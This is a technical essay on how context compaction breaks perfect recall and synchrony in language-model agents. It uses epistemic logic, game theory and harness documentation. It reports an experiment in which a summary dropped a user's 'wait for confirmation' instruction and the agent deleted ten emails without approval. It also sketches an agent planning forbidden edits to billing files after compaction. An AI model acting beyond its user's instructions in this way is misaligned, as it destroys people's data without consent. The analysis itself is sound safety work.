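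Form (d) is no weaker than the definition, even though it ignores the order of events. The proof is by induction on m + m′. The case m = m′ = 0 is immediate. Otherwise, let s be the local state that the agent shares at (r, m) and (r′, m′). If the agent was already in s one step earlier in either run, removing the repeated step leaves the local-state sequences unchanged, so the result follows from a smaller case. If not, form (d) matches (r, m − 1) with some point (r′, k′), and k′ must be less than m′ because the agent is in s at m′. By the induction hypothesis, these two points have the same sequence, so the sequence at (r, m − 1) is an initial part of the sequence at (r′, m′ − 1). Exchanging the runs gives the converse, so the two sequences are equal. Adding s to the end of both gives form (a).

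The time-reversed version of form (d) is too weak to define no learning, except in synchronous systems. The induction above works back to time 0, but the future has no last moment at which a forward induction could end.

If the system is also synchronous, perfect recall requires only that (r, m − 1) ∼ (r′, m − 1) whenever (r, m) ∼ (r′, m) and m > 0.

An agent with perfect recall can need an unlimited number of local states, because it can never return to one it has left. If it went from l to l′ and back to l, it would have reached l by two different sequences of local states. Every change therefore needs a new local state, and an agent with perfect recall and N local states can change state at most N − 1 times in a run. A language model's context has a maximum length and so finitely many possible contents, which means the agent can't have perfect recall in an endless run if its context keeps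 changing. But the number of possible contexts is so large that a real agent is far more likely to lose perfect recall through compaction than by running out of contexts.

### Remembering one's own actions

Game theorists use a stricter definition of perfect recall. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the term in 1953, required a player to remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues list, for each node, the information sets at which a player has moved on the way there and the action she took at each. She has perfect recall if all the nodes in each of her information sets have the same list.

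The two definitions differ on the forgetful penalty shooter, who chooses a side before the whistle and again before the kick. Her second information set contains one node that follows "left" and one that follows "right". The lists for these two nodes differ, so she lacks perfect recall by the game theorists' definition. If the runs model describes her with just two local states, "before the whistle" and "before the kick", she goes through the same two in every run and so satisfies Halpern and colleagues' condition. Neither state records her choice, so the condition doesn't count it as forgotten.

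To make the definitions agree, the modeller has to record each action in the local state as the agent takes it. This matters more for language models, which usually sample their output at random, than for an agent with a fixed deterministic protocol, whose earlier local states already determine its actions. If a summary keeps the emails an agent received but omits those it sent, the agent may send the same reply twice.

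In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that Kuhn's definition and two later ones are equivalent, even in games that never end. Kuhn's definition requires that any strategy without randomisation that can lead the player to one node of an information set can also lead her to every other node of that set, given suitable moves by the other players. The shooter does not meet this condition, because a strategy that begins with "left" can never bring her to the node that follows "right".

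Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add a test for perfect recall that doesn't use strategies. They treat each choice as the set of complete plays still possible after it. A player has perfect recall exactly when, for any two of her choices that share a play, one contains the other. The shooter's "left before the whistle" and "left before the kick" share the plays in which she goes left twice, but each also contains plays that the other excludes, so she lacks perfect recall.

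Bonanno (2004), in *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games*, characterises perfect recall by two independent notions, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions. Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, includes a third component, that a player's information sets must have a definite order in time. Bonanno also links memory to synchrony in *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* (2004). A player can remember her past knowledge at every node of the game, including those where somebody else moves, only if all the nodes in each information set come after the same number of moves.

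Berker and colleagues isolate the effect of memory by splitting information sets just enough to give the player perfect recall, which restores what she forgot without telling her anything she never knew. In their example, chance first selects one of two branches with equal probability, and the player never sees which. On the first branch, she gets 3 for playing L and then R, and nothing otherwise. On the second, she moves only once, and gets 1 for R and nothing for L. If she also cannot remember whether she has already moved, her best strategy is to play L with probability 1/3 at each move, for an expected payoff of 2/3. With perfect recall, she can play L first and then R, which raises her expected payoff to 3/2. If she could also see the branch, it would be 2.

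Berker and colleagues warn that the distinction between missing information and missing memory can be unclear. A modeller can turn the first into the second, without changing the strategic problem, by adding a dummy node at which the player sees the branch and then forgets it.

### What different kinds of model assume

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that most models used in AI, including influence diagrams and POMDPs, assume perfect recall by default.

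| Model | Usual memory assumption | How to represent forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and systems | none | leave information out of the local state |
| Game tree | perfect recall, including the player's own actions | put nodes with different pasts into one information set |
| POMDP | the agent can use all past observations and actions | limit the agent to a window or to finite-state memory |
| Influence diagram | no forgetting | use the limited-memory version |
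| AIXI | the complete history | make the memory part of the environment |

An influence diagram is a graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. By convention, the agent remembers at each decision everything it knew and did at earlier ones, and no-forgetting links represent this. Modellers often leave these links out of the drawing and let the software add them, so a diagram can assume perfect recall without showing it. A limited-memory influence diagram drops the convention, so each decision can use only the information supplied by the arrows into it. To represent an agent that forgets an instruction, the modeller omits the arrow from the instruction to the later decision.

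AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of general intelligence. It considers every computable environment that fits its complete history of actions and observations, gives simpler environments more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, since it needs unlimited time and memory.

Modellers have good reasons to depart from the default of perfect recall. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call it unreasonable for software agents because it takes too much memory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues add cases in which memory is plentiful. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill even though privacy rules forbid it from storing data about the driver. Many copies of a program may also run at once, with no copy seeing what the others see. Each copy may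 have perfect recall if the modeller treats it as a separate agent, but if the modeller treats them all as one agent, that agent forgets whenever the action passes from one copy to another.

Forgetting is easier to model in software than in people because forgetting by design follows predictable rules (Tewolde et al., 2024).

### Checking the inbox agent

In the inbox example, the user asks the agent to wait for confirmation in run A and to delete without asking in run B. Adding a time 0, at which the context is empty, gives these local states:

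| Time | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty |
| 1 | a₁: "suggest deletions, but do not act until I confirm" | b₁: "suggest deletions and carry them out" |
| 2 | a₂: a₁ and the list of emails | b₂: b₁ and the same list |
| 3 | c: "task: clean the inbox" | c: "task: clean the inbox" |

Only two pairs of different points are indistinguishable: (A, 0) ∼ (B, 0) and (A, 3) ∼ (B, 3). The first pair satisfies form (d) because there is no earlier time to check. For the second pair, each earlier local state in run A needs a match in run B. The empty context at time 0 has one. But a₁, the local state at time 1, has no match, and neither does a₂, because run B contains only the empty context, b₁, b₂ and c. Perfect recall therefore fails.

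Form (c) requires a₂, the last context before compaction, to match either c or an earlier context in run B, but a₂ matches none of them. Form (d) shows which distinction the agent lost, and form (c) shows that the loss happened between times 2 and 3.

Suppose that at time 4 the agent searches the stored transcript and finds the instruction. It again knows that the user wants to confirm, but the system still lacks perfect recall because (A, 3) and (B, 3) remain indistinguishable. In practice, being able to look something up may matter more than perfect recall. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, an agent's progress survives compaction because the agent can re-read its files, but a rule that is only in the context is lost if the summary omits it.

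If we remove run B, every user wants to confirm. The local states in run A are all different, so the agent can distinguish each point from every other. The agent now has perfect recall, although neither the software nor the summary has changed. Perfect recall is a property of the whole set of runs, and forgetting something that never varies does not violate it. A company could therefore invalidate a proof of perfect recall without changing the code, by offering its agent to customers who give different instructions.

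If a second compaction at time 6 produces the same summary c, the agent cannot distinguish (A, 3) from (A, 6), although different sequences lead to them. Perfect recall then fails even with a single run. The agent no longer knows where it is in the task, but it still knows that the user wants to confirm, since that is true throughout the run.

Suppose every user wants to confirm, but each has a different mailbox, and the summary is always c. The agent loses the contents of the mailbox, so it lacks perfect recall, but it still knows that it must wait. Most real agents read long and varied inputs, so they will fail a test of perfect recall. It is more useful to ask which distinctions an agent loses and whether its task depends on them.

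### False records

A record can also become false instead of disappearing. In one session from Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the user asked only for suggestions, but the summary dropped the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails without approval.

If the summary is the same in runs A and B, the agent still cannot tell the runs apart, so the formal analysis does not change, but the agent's behaviour may well change. A careful agent that reads "clean the inbox" might ask what the user wants, because the instruction is vague, but "delete promotional and spam emails" gives it no obvious reason to ask.

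The formal analysis gives the wrong result if the false summary occurs only in run A. Suppose compaction produces "delete promotional and spam emails" in run A and "carry out the suggested deletions" in run B. The contexts differ, so the agent has perfect recall over these two runs. By the definition of knowledge, it also "knows" in run A that the user wants to confirm, even though its context implies the opposite. This is because the definition depends only on whether local states differ, not on what their words mean. Perfect recall therefore ensures that the agent keeps the distinctions between runs, but its records can still be distorted. To represent distortion, a modeller can add a set of runs that the agent treats as possible, such as those in which its records are accurate. Run A lies outside this set, and the agent has a false belief in that run.

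Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* examines how far an agent could detect such changes by itself. It considers idealised agents with unlimited computing power, whose memory is part of the environment. At each step the environment supplies the agent's entire memory, which may or may not be its true history. A history is true if each step adds exactly one action and one observation and leaves all earlier entries unchanged; otherwise it is counterfeit.

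An agent that chooses its actions deterministically can test its recorded history in one way, by working out what it would have done at each step. If the recorded actions differ, the history is counterfeit, but a history can pass this test and still be false. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the history grow by N steps, deletes the last half of those steps, replaces the final remaining observation with a different one, and repeats. With N = 10, the agent loses five steps in every cycle. It never notices, because its recorded actions always agree with its policy.

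Synchrony has a practical use here, because an agent with a reliable watch can detect this trick by noticing that the history is shorter than the time elapsed. The environment then has to fabricate histories of the right length, so it must predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do so indefinitely for some agents. Reinforcement learners such as AIXI, which maximise reward, eventually settle into computable behaviour in some environments, and an environment can exploit this by switching between two invented pasts forever. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to predict, and they argue that an environment can deceive it only a finite number of times. They support these last results with arguments but not full proofs, and note one possible gap. An environment might be able to turn a true history into a false one by systematically rewriting its symbols, without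 predicting anything. Swapping all the 0s and 1s would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but Orseau and Ring do not rule out subtler transformations.

Altered memory can provably defeat every deterministic agent. The proof uses an environment that gives the agent the same memory at the first few steps and records its second action. After that, the environment gives a reward only if the agent takes a different action, and otherwise restores the same memory. A deterministic agent repeats its action each time, so it never receives a reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them at random with equal probability receives the reward about half the time.

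An agent that knows its memory may be false needs to judge how likely its present memory is, without knowing the time or its own past actions. For deterministic environments that ignore the agent's actions, Orseau and Ring propose the following probability for a memory m:

> P(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ, where the inner sum runs over the times t at which environment q produces m.

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, γₜ is a discount that gives earlier times more weight, and Γ is the sum of all the discounts. An environment that always produces m contributes its full weight, while one that produces m only at time T contributes the fraction γ_T/Γ of its weight. The probabilities depend on the choice of discount, and Orseau and Ring suspect that there is no single correct way to assign them.

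Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that its memory might be altered.

Summarisers are not adversaries, but their errors can be just as hard for the agent to detect. Comparing recorded actions with the agent's policy is a weak test of memory for a language model that samples its actions, and Orseau and Ring leave the case of random policies open. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers a more hopeful arrangement, in which the agent has a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger vulnerable one. The inbox agent could keep the user's original message in a small store that the summariser cannot edit.

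## Matching a language-model agent to the memory conditions

The inbox agent's history fits in a four-row table, but a deployed agent may make hundreds of model calls, and its harness may rewrite the context several times. To decide whether such an agent has perfect recall, a modeller needs to know when its context changes and which parts of the system count as the agent.

### The agent loop

Tirmazi and colleagues write the loop that most current agents share as an algorithm with an explicit compaction step. The harness keeps a working context I, the text it will send on the next call, and proceeds as follows:

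1. I starts as the system prompt (fixed instructions from the developer) and the tool descriptions.
2. The harness waits for a user message and appends it to I.
3. It runs a routine called Compact, which returns I unchanged if it is small enough and a shorter replacement if not.
4. It calls the model on I and appends the reply.
5. If the reply requests tools, the harness runs them, appends the results and goes back to step 3. Otherwise it shows the reply to the user and goes back to step 2.

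Because step 3 comes before every call, compaction can happen in the middle of a task, with no user watching. In Tirmazi and colleagues' example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix a type error. The agent reads the file, edits it and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the context over the limit. Compact's output becomes the new I, so it determines whether the agent still has the user's request, its record of the fix and the details of the failing tests.

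The algorithm represents I as a set, but a modeller shouldn't take this literally, because real harnesses send an ordered list. With an unordered set, an agent that read email X and then Y would be in the same state as one that read Y and then X, so perfect recall would fail before any compaction.

### Selecting items and writing summaries

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into selection and generation. A selection method treats the context as a collection of items, such as whole messages, tool results or single tokens, and keeps a subset whose total size fits a budget. A generation method, such as asking a model for a summary, may output any text that fits the budget, including words that are not in the original.

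A summary can create a false record, such as an instruction that nobody gave. A method that selects whole messages can leave things out, but every message it keeps is genuine. Selection is less safe when the items are small. Some prompt compressors delete individual tokens that carry little information, and deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Even whole messages can mislead if the harness keeps an instruction and drops the later message that withdrew it.

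Four widely used coding agents combine the methods differently:

| Agent | How it compacts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | asks a model or an OpenAI server to condense the conversation at a token threshold | mainly generation |
| Claude Code | shrinks large tool outputs first, then has the model write a structured summary | both |
| Gemini CLI | has the model write a structured snapshot at a configurable percentage of the context window | generation |
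| OpenCode | can prune old tool outputs, and summarises when the conversation exceeds the usable window | both |

Published accounts disagree about how Codex compacts its history. Tirmazi and colleagues, who studied version 0.125.0, report that a written summary replaces the history in the same way for every model. Bolin describes an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. lin-guanguo's *Codex CLI Context Management Research* reports that Codex compacts on the server for OpenAI's models and on the user's side for others, so the first two accounts may each be right about different models.

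For the inbox agent, it matters whether the user's messages survive compaction. In OpenAI's sample output, the user's message remains word for word beside the encrypted item. But OpenAI's compaction guide says only that the new context "can" include earlier items, so a proof should not assume that the user's messages survive. What survives can also depend on who starts the compaction. If a developer adds a tool in the middle of a conversation, its description survives automatic compaction but not compaction that the developer triggers.

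Claude's developer tools offer selection as a separate feature. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the server removes the oldest tool results once the input passes 100,000 tokens, by default keeping the latest three. It replaces each removed result with a placeholder, so the model can detect that something is missing and run the search again.

Anthropic also offers compaction that summarises older turns, keeps recent ones word for word and can prepare the summary in the background while the agent works. In a formal model of this system, the agent forgets when the harness replaces the older turns with the summary, which may be several steps after summarisation started.

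### Choosing the agent's boundary

The runs model leaves open which parts of a system make up an agent. For a language-model agent, a modeller could draw the boundary around a single model call, around the harness and its working context, or around the harness and its full stored transcript. Applied to the inbox agent after compaction in run A, where the user had asked it to wait, these choices give different results:

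| Boundary | Local state at time 3 | Perfect recall | Does the agent know that the user wants to confirm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | "task: clean the inbox" | holds trivially, because this agent has no earlier past | no |
| Harness and working context | "task: clean the inbox" | fails, because run B leads to the same text | no |
| Harness and full transcript | the same text, plus the transcript | holds, because the transcript only grows | yes |

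If a modeller draws the agent's boundary around one call, the agent exists only while the model writes a reply. Its local state is the input plus the tokens written so far, and nothing disappears from it during the call. The agent therefore never received the lost instruction. A whole session is then a sequence of short-lived agents, which the modeller can treat as a group whose members hand work over to each other.

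As the inbox example showed, drawing the widest boundary means attributing knowledge to the agent that it doesn't use. Let c be the working context and h the transcript, so the local state is (c, h). The modeller could choose a protocol that deletes mail only if h contains permission. But the real agent acts on c alone, so its protocol P satisfies P(c, h) = P(c, h′) for any two transcripts h and h′ that can occur with the same c. A proof that a protocol protects the user's mail doesn't apply to this agent if the protocol violates this equation. An engineer can test a real system by changing the stored transcript, keeping the context fixed, and checking whether the probabilities of the agent's later actions change.

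The safest boundary for an agent's local state depends on the claim. To show that an agent will obey an instruction, a modeller should use the working context, because a larger local state could hide a failure. To show that an agent can never learn a secret, the modeller should include the transcript and every file the agent can open, because omitting any of these could hide a leak. A single call suits questions about the model alone, such as whether it follows an instruction in its input.

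Some harnesses do read from the archive. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, which keeps the full transcript and makes a new selection from it for each user request, so a message left out for one request can return for the next. Because the transcript affects what RECAP does later, it belongs in the state of the harness, even though each model call receives only the selection.

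RECAP always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file. It ranks everything else by how strongly the model attended to it earlier and by whether it shares names, such as file names, with the new request. On coding tasks whose requirements arrive over several turns, this improved accuracy over sending the full history by 19.8 percentage points with one model and 41.2 with another. Models often use long inputs badly, so an agent can do better without perfect recall.

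The rest of this section draws the boundary around the harness and its working context, and counts time in model calls.

### Perfect recall before and after compaction

Between compactions, harnesses usually only add to the context. Bolin explains that in Codex the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. If the user changes a setting during the conversation, Codex normally appends a message about the change rather than editing the old one. Anthropic describes the same pattern for Claude Code. Editing earlier text costs money, so developers have a reason to avoid it.

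An append-only context gives an agent perfect recall. The context marks the model's replies, and the text before each reply is what the model read on that call. If the agent has the same context at two points, it therefore had the same sequence of earlier contexts at both, as the definition requires. The context also records the agent's visible actions, so it meets the game theorists' stricter condition if the modeller leaves hidden reasoning aside. The number of replies gives the time, so the system is also synchronous.

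Perfect recall can fail even without compaction. An external tool server may change its list of tools during a conversation, and if the harness replaces the old list, the agent loses access to it. Bolin also mentions an early bug that made Codex list the same tools in an inconsistent order. Losing the old order can strictly violate perfect recall, though hardly any task would depend on it.

Let f be a deterministic compaction function. If two different contexts x and y can both occur and f(x) = f(y), the agent can no longer tell those histories apart. To preserve perfect recall, f must give a different result for every context it may have to compact, and no result may match a context the agent can reach in some other way.

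Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which nearly 100,000 tokens become about 2,000 to 3,000. There are far more texts of the first length than of the second, so f would have to merge some of them if every text could occur. Only a tiny fraction of texts can occur in practice, so this argument doesn't settle the matter for a particular system. The modeller has to ask which possible histories f merges. (How long a summary must be to answer a given set of questions is a problem in communication complexity.)

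After compaction, the harness goes back to appending, so the agent remembers the summary and everything since. New information may let the agent distinguish histories that the summary merged, but the next compaction can merge more histories. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Compaction can also remove the record of an agent's own action. If Anthropic's client software compacts the history while a tool call is pending, it deletes that call before the model writes the summary. The model then makes the call again if it still needs the result. This is harmless for a search, but may not be for a payment if the original request goes through.

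Irrelevant differences can make a system appear to have perfect recall. Encryption normally produces different ciphertexts even for identical contents, so if the modeller compares encrypted compaction items as strings, nearly every pair of runs will look distinguishable. The local state should instead contain what the model receives after decryption.

Session numbers cause a similar problem. Suppose run A has session number 1 and run B has number 2, and both numbers remain after compaction. In a model with only these two runs, the agent "knows" from the number whether its user wants to confirm. Adding runs that pair each number with each kind of user removes this false knowledge.

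### Timestamps and step counts

Compaction tends to break synchrony as well, because a summary usually removes the replies that let the agent count its steps. The environment message in Bolin's example gives the working directory and command shell but not the time. The environment details listed in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* for Claude Code don't include the time either.

To guarantee synchrony, the harness has to put the current step number, or a sufficiently fine timestamp, into every input. A timestamp that shows only minutes does not distinguish two calls made in the same minute. A date at the start of a session shows only when the session began. An agent can run a command to get the time, but the answer goes out of date as the agent continues.

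A step number would let the inbox agent tell apart two steps with the same summary. It would not help the agent tell run A from run B at time 3, because the step number is the same in both and the agent could not recover the user's instruction from it.

### Random summaries

Models usually sample their output, so the same conversation can produce different summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues treat a random method as a collection of deterministic ones, and a random value ρ determines which one applies. A modeller can do the same by writing the summary as f(x, ρ) and including a separate run for each value of ρ. Tirmazi and colleagues also let the later model call use ρ, but in a deployed agent that call receives only the summary, so ρ is part of the environment.

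Suppose half of all users tell the agent to confirm before deleting. The summariser preserves this instruction with probability 0.9, and invents it for other users with probability 0.01. If the summary contains the instruction, the probability that the user gave it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The agent still doesn't know this in the strict sense, because the summariser could have invented the instruction. If the summary doesn't contain the instruction, the probability that the user gave it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 0.09. A missing instruction is therefore evidence that the user never gave one, but an agent that deletes whenever it sees none will delete without confirmation for one in ten of the users who asked it to confirm.

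The system can have a unique initial state if the model draws ρ at compaction, but not if ρ is part of the environment's initial state. In both versions, random summaries can violate the no-learning condition, because two points with the same context may lead to different summaries.

### Retrieving files and archives

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) calls compaction reversible if the system can recover what it dropped. It argues that reversibility usually matters more than a cleverer way of choosing what to keep. It predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of irreversible compactions but stay flat if the memory supports retrieval. That benefit depends on the agent retrieving the right item.

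How the formal model should treat a retrieved text depends on what triggers the retrieval. If the harness always reloads the text before the next call, the text is never missing when the agent acts, so the modeller can count it as remembered. If the text is loaded only when the language model searches for it, the search can restore knowledge but not perfect recall, as in the inbox example.

After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main project instructions from disk, but rules that apply only to certain files disappear until the agent opens a matching file. If such a rule forbids manual edits to billing files, the agent could plan a manual edit after compaction and see the rule only when it opens the file.

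According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files after compaction. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Re-reading a file is a new observation, since another program may have changed the contents. An agent that needs to know what it saw earlier has to search a transcript or a saved copy.

### Notes the agent writes to itself

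An agent that can write notes partly controls what it will remember. Suppose the inbox agent writes "wait for confirmation" in run A and nothing in run B. If the harness loads the note after compaction, the agent can tell the runs apart, which it could not do if it had written nothing in either. In a game tree, the modeller should treat writing a note as a move, and put two later nodes in the same information set only if the agent would have the same notes and context at both.

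A note is useful only if it reaches the context. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes from earlier sessions, whichever comes first. The rest is part of the environment until the agent opens the file. Anthropic's context editing can warn the model before removing old tool results, so that the model can save them.

An agent can start with notes from earlier sessions, so two runs can begin with different local states and the system has no unique initial state. The notes can be wrong because the model misunderstood something or another program changed the file, so a modeller should treat them as possibly false, like a user's messages.

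### Discarded reasoning

Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and the next call may not include it. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes inputs and outputs carrying over between steps without the reasoning. OpenAI now offers a setting that carries earlier reasoning forward on models that support it.

Recent Claude models can reuse their reasoning if everything before it is unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, Opus cannot read Fable's reasoning, but Fable can read it again if the developer switches back. The agent can therefore forget its reasoning and later recover it without taking any action.

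Suppose a user asks an agent to think of a number for a guessing game. The agent picks 17 in its reasoning and replies "ready". If the harness discards the reasoning, the agent's next context is the same as if it had picked 64, so it cannot tell which number it picked.

Whether this violates perfect recall depends on what the modeller counts as a step. If each call is one step, the local state is the input, and the reasoning is part of how the protocol produces a reply. The number 17 was then never in the local state, so perfect recall still holds under Halpern and colleagues' definition when the number is dropped. If each token is a step, the local state contains 17 during the call and loses it afterwards, so perfect recall fails. A modeller can usually treat a call as one step, but should include the reasoning if later actions depend on a plan that the agent did not write anywhere else.

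### System features and memory conditions

The table treats each model call as one step. An unread transcript has no row because it changes nothing the agent acts on.

| Feature | Perfect recall | Synchrony | No learning and unique initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only context | holds: the context determines all earlier ones | holds: the agent can count its replies | no learning usually fails: new messages separate runs |
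| Old tool results cleared, replies kept | usually fails: different results get the same placeholder | holds: the replies remain countable | no effect: clearing adds no information |
| Deterministic summary | usually fails: different histories can give the same summary | usually fails: the summary removes the replies | no effect: equal contexts give equal summaries |
| Random summary | usually fails: one shared outcome can merge two histories | usually fails, for the same reason as above | no learning can fail: equal contexts can give different summaries; no unique initial state if ρ is part of it |
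| Text the harness always reloads | preserved for that text if the file is unchanged: no call lacks it | no effect: the text contains no step count | no learning can fail: an outside change to the file can separate runs |
| Search the model must request | not restored: the agent lacks the text until it searches | not restored: any time it finds goes out of date | no learning can fail: results can separate runs |
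| Notes the agent writes | depends on the protocol: only what the agent recorded and the harness loads survives | holds only if the notes record every step | no unique initial state if earlier sessions left different notes |
| Discarded reasoning | no effect: the local state never included it | no effect: the replies remain countable | no effect: discarding adds no information |
| Step number in every input | not enough: different runs share the same numbers | holds: each step has its own number | no effect: every run has the same numbers |

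## Which laws of knowledge hold when an agent forgets

A language-model agent usually loses perfect recall after compaction, and often synchrony too. A proof about the agent can then fail at a step that looks like plain logic, such as "it knew this a moment ago, so it knows it now". Logicians have worked out the conditions under which such steps are valid.

### Five laws linking knowledge and time

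Halpern and colleagues add operators for time to the logic of knowledge. ○φ means that φ is true at the next step, and □φ that φ is true now and at every later step. φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or later, and that φ is true until then. Lφ is short for ¬K¬φ, "the agent considers φ possible". They discuss five axioms:

| Axiom | In words | Valid with |
|---|---|---|
| KT1: K□φ ⇒ □Kφ | If the agent knows that φ will always be true, it will always know φ. | perfect recall |
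| KT2: K○φ ⇒ ○Kφ | If the agent knows that φ will be true at the next step, it will know φ at the next step. | perfect recall and synchrony |
| KT3: Kφ₁ ∧ ○(Kφ₂ ∧ ¬Kφ₃) ⇒ L(Kφ₁ U (Kφ₂ U ¬φ₃)) | If the agent knows φ₁ now, and at the next step will know φ₂ but not φ₃, it considers a future possible in which it knows φ₁, then knows φ₂, until φ₃ is false. | perfect recall |
| KT4: Kφ₁ U Kφ₂ ⇒ K(Kφ₁ U Kφ₂) | If the agent will go on knowing φ₁ until it knows φ₂, it already knows this. | no learning |
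| KT5: ○Kφ ⇒ K○φ | If the agent will know φ at the next step, it already knows that φ will be true then. | no learning and synchrony |

KT3 prevents an agent from coming to doubt what it was once certain of. If the agent will not know φ₃ at the next step, then φ₃ is false at some point of a run r′ that the agent will be unable to rule out. An agent with perfect recall never again considers a run possible once it has ruled it out, so it must consider r′ possible now. In r′ it also passes through the same local states in the same order as in the actual run, which is why φ₁ and φ₂ appear in the formula. If φ₁ and φ₂ are trivially true, KT3 reduces to ○¬Kφ ⇒ ¬K□φ, which means that an agent that will not know φ at the next step does not know now that φ will always be true.

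KT1 follows from KT3, but not vice versa. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, conjectured that KT1 was the only axiom needed for perfect recall, but van der Meyden disproved this.

A set of axioms is complete for a class of systems if it is enough to prove every formula that is true throughout all of them. Halpern and colleagues start from the S5 laws of knowledge and the usual laws of time, and prove that these additions give completeness:

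| Conditions on the system | Axioms to add |
|---|---|
| none, synchrony, a unique initial state, or both | none |
| perfect recall | KT3 |
| perfect recall and synchrony | KT2 |
| no learning | KT4 |
| no learning and synchrony | KT5 |
| perfect recall and no learning | KT3 and KT4 |
| perfect recall, no learning and synchrony | KT2 and KT5 |
| no learning, synchrony and a unique initial state | KT2, KT5, and "all agents know the same things" |

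Most deployed agents both forget and learn, so they belong in the top row. No general law links what such an agent knows now to what it will know later. Putting a step number in every input makes the system synchronous, but synchrony provides such a law only if the agent also has perfect recall. A law can still hold for some statements in a particular system. For example, if a harness copies the user's instructions into every context, KT1 holds for statements about those instructions.

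Some combinations of assumptions have no complete set of axioms that a computer could list. For two or more agents, one such combination is no learning and a unique initial state without synchrony. If the language can also express common knowledge, only the systems in the top and bottom rows have such a set.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2014), in *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend these results to formulas that quantify over objects, such as "for every email x, the agent knows that x is unread". They allow only one free variable within the scope of each knowledge or time operator, which excludes formulas such as "for all emails x and y, the agent knows that x is a reply to y".

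The meaning of "no learning" also varies between authors. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2006), in *The Tree of Knowledge in Action*, use it for a different condition, which they also call "no miracles". If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, it still cannot do so after the same event has happened in both. The inbox agent can learn from the user's first message without violating this condition, because the messages in runs A and B are different events.

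### Proving KT2 and breaking it

To prove KT2, suppose K○φ is true at (r, m), and take any point that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1). By synchrony, this point has time m + 1, so call it (r′, m + 1). Synchrony also gives the agent a new local state at every step, so its local-state sequence has one entry per step. By perfect recall, the sequences at (r, m + 1) and (r′, m + 1) are the same. Removing the last entry from each shows that (r, m) ∼ (r′, m). Since the agent knows ○φ at (r, m), ○φ is true at (r′, m), so φ is true at (r′, m + 1). This holds for every point the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1), so the agent knows φ at (r, m + 1).

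The proof of KT5 goes in the opposite direction, using the no-learning condition to get from (r, m) ∼ (r′, m) to (r, m + 1) ∼ (r′, m + 1).

For the inbox agent, let φ be "the user has asked for confirmation", which is true in run A from time 1 onwards and never true in run B. At (A, 2) the context still contains the user's message, so the agent can distinguish this point from every other and knows that φ will be true at time 3. At both (A, 3) and (B, 3) the context is "task: clean the inbox", and φ is false at (B, 3), so the agent no longer knows φ at (A, 3). K○φ is therefore true at (A, 2), but ○Kφ is false. The system is synchronous over these steps, so the failure is due only to the lack of perfect recall. KT1 fails at the same point because φ stays true for the rest of run A, and KT3 must fail with it.

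KT4 and KT5 fail earlier, at (A, 0), but this failure is harmless. The agent is about to know φ, but it does not yet know that φ will be true because it cannot rule out run B. It learns which run it is in when the message arrives.

The safety proof for the inbox agent assumed that once the agent knows what the user wants, it will keep knowing it. Perfect recall guarantees this for a stable statement, meaning one that, in every run, stays true once it becomes true. If the agent knows a stable φ, it also knows □φ, and by KT1 it will always know φ. "The user has asked for confirmation" is stable because nothing can undo the request, but "the user wants confirmation" is not, since users can change their minds. A careful proof would use the stable statement and deal with withdrawn instructions separately.

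### Passing facts

Even an agent with perfect recall can stop knowing something. If it has an accurate clock, it knows at noon that it is noon. A minute later it cannot know this, because the statement is no longer true, but it still knows that it was noon a minute ago. None of the five axioms has the form Kφ ⇒ ○Kφ, which would make all knowledge permanent.

Without a constant view of a clock, an agent may not know at noon that it is noon. Suppose it reads the time at 11:59 and then waits for a slow tool while its context stays the same. At 11:59 it knows that it will be noon in a minute, but at noon it does not know that it is noon, because its context will be the same at 12:01. KT2 fails even though the agent has perfect recall, because the system is not synchronous.

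An agent with perfect recall can also stop knowing a fact that is still true. Suppose it lists a folder and sees a backup file, which another program may delete at any moment. One step later the file may still be there, but the agent no longer knows that it is. More memory would not help, so the agent has to list the folder again to find out.

### The laws that survive, and logical omniscience

The S5 laws hold at every moment even if the agent forgets everything between moments, because their proofs do not depend on memory. So after compaction, the inbox agent still knows that it does not know whether the user asked for confirmation, but it won't necessarily ask.

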